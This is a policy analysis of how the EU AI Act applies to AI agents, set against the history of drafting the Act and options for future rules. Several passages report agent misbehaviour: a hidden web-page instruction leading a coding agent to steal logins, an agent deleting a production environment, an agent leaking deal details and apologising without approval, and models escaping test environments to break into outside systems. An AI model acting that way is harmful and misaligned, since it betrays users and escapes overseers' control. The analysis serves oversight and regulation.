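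| Personal assistant that handles email and travel | Transparency duties | Data protection law |

They advise a provider to start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is difficult for a general-purpose agent because customers choose its tasks. The provider can restrict what customers may use the agent for, or design the agent to meet the strictest rules the provider can foresee.

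The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make that choice more urgent, since they treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. For example, if OpenAI advertised a Dot by showing it choosing between job applicants, banning recruitment in the terms of service probably wouldn't keep it from being classified as high-risk.

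The draft also treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system, according to a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, so a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect the classification. An approval button would change a recruitment agent's autonomy level, but the agent would be high-risk either way.

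In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. For example, whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the provider foresaw it in its original assessment. A provider that can't tell how its agent has changed can't apply that test, or show that the system in use still behaves like the one it assessed.

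Suppose a recruitment agent saves notes about which candidates managers liked and uses them to rank later applicants. After six months it may rank people quite differently. If the provider logs every note and repeats a fixed set of test applications each week, it can trace the drift and perhaps correct it. If the agent's parameters change with every decision, or the model's developer replaces the model without notice, tracing the cause is much harder. Since most agents have fixed parameters, fewer providers may be unable to comply than this example suggests. The high-risk duties for recruitment also don't apply until December 2027.

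### Accuracy without a correct answer

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) accepts that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but argues that many of its duties suit them badly. In a shorter article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), Gardhouse and Oueslati, who work at the nonprofit The Future Society, conclude that the Act "applies to agents in principle, but falls short in practice". The longer paper focuses on agents that are high-risk and use a systemic-risk model. The Act attaches the most duties to these agents, so any gap the researchers find there is likely to be at least as wide for other agents.

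Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and some tasks have no single correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Measuring consistency doesn't help much, because in practice evaluators measure it as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

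They find robustness more promising, but the Act describes it mainly in terms of technical faults, backups and fail-safe plans. An agent can fail without any component breaking. When Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

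Other AI systems also face questions that have no correct answer. A chatbot that recommends who should get housing has this problem even if an official makes the final decision, and Gardhouse and colleagues cite a legal commentary that makes a similar criticism of AI in general. Some agents' work is also easy to check, such as whether the flight-booking agent found a flight within the customer's budget.

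A technical standard could deal with much of this by requiring evaluators to measure forbidden actions as well as good outcomes. An evaluator who saw no unauthorised payments in about 3,000 independent, representative test runs could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. This result wouldn't show whether a housing decision was fair. It also wouldn't show how the system responds to swindlers, whose behaviour wouldn't match the representative runs, so the evaluator would need separate tests with deliberate attacks.

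Article 9 covers some of what Article 15 misses, because it requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. But it applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, often chooses the agent's tools and permissions. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the deployer's duties relating to performance amount to monitoring and keeping logs.

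### Misuse duties that fall on model providers

The Act's strongest duties on misuse apply to providers of systemic-risk models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft. Gardhouse and colleagues think this is partly sensible, because a model's developer decides who gets access and can build in safeguards once for everyone. But the developer can't see every scaffold, and safeguards that block a single harmful request may not detect a long series of actions that each look harmless.

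Article 15(5) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them from attack, and lists familiar threats such as corrupted training data and inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that this list reflects older systems. They describe an attack in which instructions hidden on a web page led Google's coding agent Antigravity to steal a user's login details.

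The wording of Article 15(5) seems broad enough to cover that attack. It requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses, and the longer paper accepts that this covers many kinds of manipulation. A standard could explain what that means for an agent that reads web pages. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing permissions outside the model. If the payment software blocks any transfer above 200 euros, a hidden instruction to the agent can't get a larger one through.

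Agents that aren't high-risk are a larger problem, because Article 15 doesn't apply to them, so a better standard under it wouldn't help. A flight-booking agent can lose a customer's money without operating in any of the Act's high-risk fields. If it uses a small model that falls outside the systemic-risk duties, neither the model's developer nor the agent's provider has a specific duty under the Act to protect it from hidden instructions. Other laws may still apply.

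### Data rules that assume a fixed dataset

Article 10 sets rules for how providers of high-risk systems manage data for training, validation and testing. They have to record where personal data came from and the original reason for collecting it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent also gathers data while it works, often for purposes nobody specified beforehand. An assistant that books a medical appointment may need to share the patient's medical history but shouldn't share their bank balance. In 2025, a start-up's agent revealed confidential details of a possible acquisition to an outsider and then, without approval, sent an apology.

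This is a real risk, but less clearly a fault in the AI Act. Article 10 is mainly about how companies build a system, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what happens to personal data afterwards. The GDPR already limits companies to using necessary data for stated purposes, and it requires them to review their data protection assessments when the risk changes. Gardhouse and colleagues recognise this division, but they are concerned that the assessments work best when someone can describe the data processing in advance.

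Guidance could require companies to assess an agent's permissions instead of trying to predict every task. For example, a company might record that its assistant, when dealing with a clinic, can read the user's calendar and medical letters but can't open bank statements. The same approach would suit a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, because it can also repeat private information in the wrong setting.

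The Act has a different gap for consumer agents. According to the European Commission, a person who uses AI for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer under the Act. When Ben has his Dot shop for him, OpenAI has the duties of a provider, but Ben has no duties as a deployer. That seems reasonable for groceries, but it is harder to defend when private individuals' agents send thousands of messages to people who never agreed to deal with them.

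### Impact assessments that go out of date

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or certain insurance risks. They must update the assessment when circumstances change. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional assessments suit agents badly, because an agent's behaviour may change between them. They also object that the duty generally leaves out private employers.

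The Article 27 assessment duty doesn't apply to a private employer, whether it uses an agent or an ordinary CV-scoring program. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool wasn't an agent, yet it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities. If legislators want private employers to carry out these assessments, they can amend Article 27 without defining agents.

The timing of these assessments is easier to fix. The Commission plans a template for them, and could use it to ask deployers to repeat certain tests after a new tool, a new model or a set number of decisions. Testing would then work more like it does under the trigger points in the Code of Practice. A council that uses an agent to allocate housing could test it every month on the same 500 invented applications and investigate if the approval rate for any group changed by more than an agreed amount.

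Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that well-resourced people will benefit most from agents. The Act addresses this mostly through voluntary measures. A product safety law probably couldn't do much more, and subsidies or public services may address the problem better.

### A stop button for actions that cannot be undone

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let people understand, override and interrupt them, including through a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that an agent may act too fast for a person to follow and do things nobody can reverse. Their example is Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service.

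If an agent acts every two seconds and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and respond, the agent will take about 15 more actions before it stops. Stopping can also cause harm. If a worried customer stops the flight-booking agent after it has paid for a non-refundable hotel in Lisbon but before it buys the flight, the customer has a hotel but no flight.

This seems to be the strongest of the five criticisms, but a standard could still address much of it. A provider could make the agent reserve everything before it pays for anything, hold large payments for ten minutes, or require approval before it deletes data. Article 14 requires oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", which allows such measures. They would slow the agent, though, and customers buy agents largely to avoid supervising them. They also work only if the agent can't bypass them, and in several incidents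 in 2026 agents escaped their test environments.

Gardhouse and colleagues identify another weakness that a standard can't fully repair. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to implement, but the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to implement them. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system, but the researchers doubt that these duties extend to complex oversight systems. The same weakness would affect a high-risk system that only makes recommendations.

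### Whether agents need their own legal category

Most of these gaps also exist for AI that isn't agentic, although agents often make them worse:

| Gap | Does it affect other AI? | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answer to measure accuracy against | Yes, such as chatbots that give advice | Standards |
| Hidden instructions, in high-risk agents | Yes, but agents can act on them | Standards |
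| Hidden instructions, in other agents | Yes, usually with less harm | A new duty, if other laws don't cover it |
| Personal data used in the wrong setting | Yes, such as chatbots with memory | Guidance |
| Impact assessments that go out of date | Yes | Guidance or a template |
| Private employers exempt from impact assessments | Yes | An amendment to Article 27 |
| Actions that nobody can reverse | Yes, such as automated trading | Mostly standards |
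| Deployers not clearly required to set up oversight | Yes | An amendment, or perhaps guidance |
| Harm from several companies' agents interacting | Yes, such as pricing software | Guidance at first, perhaps new law |

These judgments are debatable, but they suggest the Commission and its critics disagree less than they appear to. Gardhouse and Oueslati don't ask for a new legal category. They want standards that explain how oversight, data management and accuracy apply to agents. They also want the AI Office to clarify what model providers must do about foreseeable use in agents, loss of control, and risks that arise only when agents interact.

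The last of those risks is the hardest to fit into the Act because most of the Act's duties apply to a single company's model or system. Gardhouse and colleagues cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins. If shopping agents from five companies pushed up prices in the same way, each provider could truthfully report that its own agent had passed its tests. Guidance could recommend that providers test their agents alongside others, but it couldn't easily establish who should pay for the harm or which company had to change its product.

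The best argument for a separate category is that it could cover agents outside the high-risk list, such as one that manages a family's savings. One set of duties for all agents would also be simpler than a new rule for every kind of action, and it might cover an action nobody had thought to list. But drafters would first have to agree on a definition, and the EDPS's would exclude a single agent with full access to a bank account.

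Under the July guidelines, the duty to disclose depends on whether an agent can interact with people, which is easier to check than whether a system is agentic. Legislators could write a similar rule for any AI system that can spend a customer's money. It would cover Ben's Dot and the flight-booking agent but not the weather chatbot, and it would still apply if companies stopped calling these products agents.

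## What goes wrong when a new capability arrives while rules are being written

The AI Act is a poor fit for agents partly because of when legislators wrote it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while they were negotiating the Act. Capable agents appeared about two years later, while experts were drafting the documents that explain how to comply with it.

### ChatGPT and the late chapter on general-purpose models

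The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, put heavy duties on listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, and required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. It had no rules for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* explains that policymakers first meant the Act to cover only applications, and extended it to the underlying models after ChatGPT's launch.

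The 2021 proposal worked well only if whoever trained a program also chose its purpose. If a company had built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, the company would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements, including those about training data it had never seen. OpenAI knew the data but would have had no duties for the tool.

Governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT, which often gets the credit for exposing it. In November 2021 the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, discussed a draft under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself have brought it under the Act. By 6 December 2022 the Council had changed its mind. The position it adopted that day would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and left the Commission to work out how. ChatGPT had launched only six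 days earlier, so governments must have written nearly all of the position before then.

ChatGPT made the question urgent and shifted attention from systems to models. The European Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 placed duties directly on developers of "foundation models", which they train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The developer of a foundation model of any size would have had to register it and to assess and reduce its risks. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules of this kind and proposed codes of conduct instead.

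Negotiators agreed on a compromise on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. All providers of general-purpose models would have basic duties, and providers of models with systemic risk would have additional ones. A model would be presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Neither the Council's position nor the Parliament's had contained a compute threshold. The threshold probably helped to settle the dispute, because it kept binding rules for the largest models while sparing most European developers the heavier duties. But negotiators chose it before any reasoning model had been released. OpenAI released the first one six weeks after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

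Whether ChatGPT was a new capability type is also debatable. Developers had been able to pay for access to GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family, since 2020. ChatGPT added training for conversation, a simple interface and free access, and it reached 100 million users in about two months. An official who watched only training compute would probably have seen little reason for alarm. The larger change was in who could use the model and for what. The use-based proposal made no provision for a product whose customers decided what to use it for.

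### Agents and the second round of drafting

The Act left much of the detail to later documents. Two of these, the Code of Practice for model providers and the technical standards for high-risk systems, dealt with the arrival of agents very differently.

Experts began drafting the Code in autumn 2024. That October, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025. The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, took account of such products. It treats new tools and wider access as possible reasons to reassess a model and lists loss of control among the risks companies must examine. The drafters could adapt because they were revising a voluntary document every few months and didn't need a parliamentary vote on each change. Most leading Western developers signed, according to Bertuzzi, though Meta did not.

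The standards took much longer. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Legislators then postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to explain. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to the late standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

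Postponement was a reasonable response to the immediate problem, since companies would otherwise have had to follow rules that nobody had spelled out. But it also extends the exemption for systems already in service, so a recruitment agent that a company introduces in early 2027 could avoid, perhaps for years, duties that would have applied under the original timetable.

The regulation also changes who supervises agents. The AI Office will generally be the only supervisor of a system if the same corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The office would therefore supervise OpenAI's Dots, while a national authority would usually supervise a start-up's AI travel agent built on OpenAI's model. If a national authority asks the office to act on a system that only the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. METR's latest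 estimate is that the length of task leading models can finish doubles in less than four months.

Officials are still deciding how much separate attention agents need. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside representatives, met on 16 November and discussed agents as one possible topic for its future work.

### The incidents of summer 2026

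In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* calls the OpenAI case the first documented escape to end in an attack on another company's live systems.

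Both disclosures came just before the Commission gained the power to act on them. The duties for providers of general-purpose models had applied since 2 August 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Legislators probably meant the one-year delay to give companies time to adjust. A company might argue that the Commission can't fine it for something that happened during that year, even though the duty already existed.

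Accounts differ on how the EU found out. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, told The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public. Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not pass the information on to the Parliament.

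The EU may not always hear about such incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had a duty to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the reporting rules. If so, the Commission would depend on companies to report voluntarily, which the least careful companies would have the least reason to do.

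### Whether the research exclusion covers an escape

The legal dispute is about Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model or system from the Act's scope before it goes on the market or into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape doesn't obviously fit that definition.

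The exclusion is meant to encourage companies to look for dangerous abilities before release. If every test brought legal duties, companies would probably run fewer tests or less realistic ones. But the exclusion assumes that a model under test can't harm anyone outside the laboratory, which was a much safer assumption for chatbots than it is for agents.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, he also thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.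 The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident also affected customers in the EU.

Scannell seems to have the better argument on the wording, at least for a model that nobody outside the company can use. In EU product law, a company places a product on the market by supplying it, and a company hasn't supplied a model that escapes. The Commission's theory replaces that test with one based on effects, but Article 2(8) doesn't mention effects.

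The Commission has other arguments that depend less on this theory:

- One of the OpenAI models was probably already on the market. The Next Web says the company's flagship, Sol, took part, and that developers had compared Sol with a rival on a coding leaderboard that month. The exclusion ends once a company places a model on the market.
- An unreleased model may legally be a version of a released one. If it shares its large pre-training run with a product on sale, the Commission could treat the two as one model under its lifecycle rule.
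- Some duties clearly begin before release, such as the duty to notify the Commission that a model will pass the compute threshold.

OpenAI could answer the first of these arguments by pointing to the other model. Andrš (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, but argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases. The question matters well beyond the Hugging Face case because companies increasingly use their own models for AI research. If internal use is always exempt, a company could run its most capable agents for months before most of its duties began.

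The Act's wording also makes that argument difficult. Its definition of putting a system into service includes supply for the provider's own use "in the Union", but OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in the United States. The first argument therefore looks most promising for the Commission, which could argue that OpenAI had a model on the EU market, had a duty to assess that model's systemic risks, and misjudged what the model could do.

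### Where the Commission's inquiries stand

The Commission's first reported use of its new powers came within weeks. In early September, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that it had sent information requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't name the developers. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen later told the Act's Scientific Panel that one topic of the requests was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

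On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, Uuk reports, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

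Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exclusion. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or findings against either company. A finding could lead to a fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

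The Commission says it doesn't need a new law. On 9 October, Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That may be right, but it depends on an interpretation of the exclusion that no court has tested.

The AI Office's small staff is a separate problem. The Next Web reports that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the office as a whole was adding 38. With so few people, a spectacular incident can pull staff away from other work. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover risks to fundamental rights.

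### Why Italy and China acted sooner

Other authorities responded to ChatGPT much faster than the EU as a whole:

| Response | Time after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|
| Italy restricts ChatGPT under data protection law | 4 months |
| China's rules for generative AI take effect | 8.5 months |
| The US president issues an executive order on AI, since revoked | 11 months |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 12 months |
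| The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply | 32 months |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | 44 months |

Italy acted fastest because it didn't need to write new rules. Its data protection authority already had powers under the GDPR, which applies to personal data whatever technology a company uses. Officials only had to ask whether OpenAI had a legal basis for using people's data and had told those people about it, not whether ChatGPT was a new kind of product. OpenAI made changes, and the service returned within a month.

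This route works only for harms that an existing law already covers. For example, data protection law gave Italy no basis for asking whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny. That law has the same advantage, because the court won't need to decide whether the agent was on the market or what type of AI it was. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

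China wrote separate rules for each type of technology, so officials didn't have to reopen a general AI law when a new type arrived. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, took effect in January 2023. When ChatGPT became popular, agencies could reuse parts of both. They published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August.

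The drawback is that each new type may need another layer of rules. The comparison also makes China look somewhat better than it should. Government agencies issued China's rules, while the AI Act needed agreement between the European Parliament and the national governments. A slower process gives companies and the public more chance to object. Political control of online content was also one of the aims of China's rules.

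China's rules on generative AI have a gap much like the EU's. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering a service to the public in China, so they might not apply if an agent escaped from a test there.

### How long the delay usually is

One attempt to measure regulatory delay more systematically covers six AI milestones, including language models, driverless vehicles and protein prediction, in the EU, the US, the UK and China. For each milestone, it records when developers announced the capability, when a government first formally recognised it, and when a binding rule took effect. The data run from 2017 to the end of 2025.

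The analysis gives two medians for China's response time, 10.2 months and 31 months. The first appears to count every milestone separately, which makes China look fast, partly because one set of rules can count as two quick responses. The August 2023 rules, for example, came 8.5 months after ChatGPT and 5 months after GPT-4.

The second figure comes from a version of the analysis that merges milestones. The dates suggest that it treats successive language models as one capability, starting with GPT-3 in May 2020, about 31 months before China's deep synthesis rules took effect. That would leave three capabilities for China. A binding rule came after about 9.5 months for driverless vehicles and 31 months for language models, and protein prediction still had none when the data ended. The median wait is 31 months.

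China's unfinished case is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2020. Its delay was at least 61 months. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, because the researcher knows only that the delay is longer than the time observed. Leaving it out would reduce China's median to about 20 months, because only the two faster cases would remain. The US and the UK had too many unfinished cases for a median to be calculated for either.

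For the EU, the analysis gives a range of 32 to 62 months. These figures match the time from the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-3, respectively, to August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The EU's response to ChatGPT looks faster only because ChatGPT came out later, since the same law applied to both from the same day.

The choice between the shorter and longer figures therefore depends on whether ChatGPT was a new capability or an improved version of GPT-3. Someone who considers it new measures the delay from November 2022, while someone who considers it an improvement measures from 2020 and gets a much longer delay. The longer figures seem better for estimating how long a new type of capability can go without rules, and the shorter ones for estimating how soon governments react once the public notices.

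None of these numbers is a reliable average, because the analysis covers only six milestones, chosen after their importance was known. The way it dates "recognition" also favors governments. It counts the EU as anticipating ChatGPT by 19 months because the Act's first draft appeared in April 2021, but that draft contained no rules for general-purpose models.

Even the EU's shorter delay is long compared with the pace of AI. By METR's older estimate, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every seven months, which would mean about 24-fold growth in 32 months. A rule that takes that long will apply to agents very different from the ones its drafters tested.

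### Six failures and their early signs

The failures in these cases are different enough that an official would look for each in a different place:

| Failure | Early sign | Case |
|---|---|---|
| No category fits | Nobody can say which company owes a duty | General-purpose models under the 2021 proposal |
| Negotiators adopt a proxy in haste | The number appears only in the final talks | The 10^25 FLOP threshold |
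| An assumption goes stale | A rule depends on a fact that nobody checks any more | The developer of a model also chooses its use |
| An exemption swallows the new case | Serious incidents happen at an exempt stage | Agents that escape during tests |
| Standards lag behind the law | A duty's start date comes before the instructions for meeting it | High-risk systems |
| A rushed category catches too much | Ordinary products meet the definition | The Council's 2022 definition of general-purpose systems |

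The last case received little attention because the definition never became law. The Council's text listed translation, speech recognition and image recognition as examples of general-purpose functions. A company that sold a simple dictation program could have had to meet some of the requirements for high-risk AI unless it ruled out high-risk uses. China's April 2023 draft made a similar mistake by requiring AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model developer could guarantee. The final version called for effective measures to improve accuracy.

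Lawmakers can also make a category too broad when they aren't rushed. The 2026 amendment narrows the Act's definition of a "safety component" because the original could have classed too many products as high-risk. The new definition excludes AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance.

The same amendment suggests that legislators can add a category quickly without making it too wide. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to providers that intend their systems to produce such material, and to providers that don't take reasonable precautions when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. It exempts medical uses and doesn't stop companies from developing image generation in general. The drafters had an easier task than the negotiators of 2023, though, because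 they could describe the harm precisely and had already seen it happen.

Correcting one failure can cause another, as when the category missing in 2021 led to a hasty proxy in 2023. The same could happen with the research exclusion. If legislators removed it for any model that can reach the internet, the rules would cover the summer's incidents, but also a university student testing a shopping agent on a laptop. Removing it only for models above 10^25 FLOP would still exempt the student, but would also exempt a company whose smaller model broke into a hospital's network.

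## Writing rules that can absorb a new type

Drafters make these mistakes partly because of a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which policy researchers now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can still steer it cheaply but can't tell which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

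Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix, since he didn't expect better forecasts to solve this problem. Someone drafting an AI rule should therefore ask how soon an official would learn that the rule no longer fits, and who could change it without a new law.

To compare the drafting choices, suppose that on 1 March 2027 Tessel, a company with 40 employees, releases an AI travel agent that can hire other companies' agents. If a customer's trip requires a visa, a boat charter and arrangements for a dog, Tessel's agent finds agents that accept paid work, gives each one part of the job and pays it from the customer's account. Tessel built a scaffold around a year-old downloadable model and didn't train a model itself.

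Many safeguards depend on one company being able to see the whole job. A provider's filters check the requests that reach its own agent, and its logs record what that agent did. If a criminal uses Tessel's product to split a fraud into ten harmless-looking errands, each of the ten hired agents may behave exactly as its provider's tests predicted, and only Tessel's scaffold will hold the full plan.

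### Broad definitions

The simplest choice is to define the technology broadly enough that the law covers new types automatically. A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) does this for frontier models. It covers any model, or system combining several models, that shows "or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition contains no compute figure and names no particular task. Tessel's product combines several models, so it might qualify even though no single company provides them all.

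The definition's weakness is the phrase "could be modified". A skilled team could probably modify most capable downloadable models to do something dangerous, and a developer can't know what strangers will get its model to do. The definition works better as a reason for an agency to look at a product than as a basis for penalties.

A general duty of care goes further and needs no category of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted one for AI companies. Such a duty requires a company to take reasonable care whatever it builds, so a court can apply it to Tessel as easily as to a chatbot. But courts usually decide what was reasonable after someone has suffered harm, and they generally limit liability to harm that a company could have foreseen. A duty of care may therefore be less useful against the first harm from a new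 type than against the second.

### Thresholds an agency can change, and designation

The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend limited parts of the law through delegated acts, which do not require the full legislative procedure. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can use them to change the compute threshold for systemic-risk models and to add benchmarks and indicators. Under Article 97, it has to consult national experts, and the Parliament or the Council can block an act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also withdraw the power.

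This works for updating a number that has become outdated, such as a compute threshold that covers too many ordinary models, but it is slow. Even if nobody objects, the waiting period alone is close to METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and the Commission first has to draft the act. Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses, but only within areas the Act already lists, such as employment and education. Travel isn't one of them, so bringing Tessel's agent under the high-risk rules would probably take an amendment by the Parliament and the Council.

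Designation is faster and more flexible. Under Article 52, the Commission can declare that a model poses systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission should consider, which include not only size and training compute but also the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can use, its ability to learn new tasks and its number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

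This is probably the Act's best tool for reaching a capability nobody foresaw, because officials can act on evidence about one model before anyone has defined a class. But it applies only to models. If the Commission designated the model inside Tessel's product, the new duties would fall on a developer that may never have heard of Tessel and can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Tessel could also switch to another model the next day.

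### If-then commitments

Another option is to agree on a response before the capability exists. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the idea. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and must delay the model until they are ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would need to stop ordinary users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model. The companies' own safety frameworks use the same structure.

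The approach has a political advantage, because people who disagree about when X will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. It also requires relatively little before X arrives, apart from the testing. But an ability can arrive abruptly, as one did on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, so a company that starts building safeguards only after a positive test may have very little time to finish them.

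The larger problem with an unforeseen type is that somebody has to fill in X. Nobody would have written "if an agent hires strangers' agents" without first imagining such an agent. A drafter can partly avoid this by making the trigger a failed assumption instead of a named ability. The Code of Practice does this by requiring companies to list the conditions under which their safety reasoning would no longer hold, but this still catches only the assumptions somebody noticed.

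### Duties on companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies that spend above a certain amount a year on AI research or computing power, rather than to a particular kind of model. They count five to ten US companies at the frontier. The law would cover such a company whatever it built next, and many of the company's duties would concern its procedures, such as how it protects valuable algorithms or guards against sabotage by employees.

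The argument for regulating companies rather than models rests on how quickly triggers based on model properties go out of date. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. It is also unclear what should count as training compute. If a covered model discovers a better architecture, and its developer uses that architecture to train a new model with much less compute, should the new model be covered because of where its design came from? A rule that covers companies avoids this question because the same company trained both models.

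Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can yet write rules triggered by dangerous properties themselves, because researchers disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them. They think that for now regulation should mainly be used to collect evidence, both before such properties emerge and while they do. This is a reasonable response to the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a government doesn't know what to prohibit but can identify who is likely to find out first.

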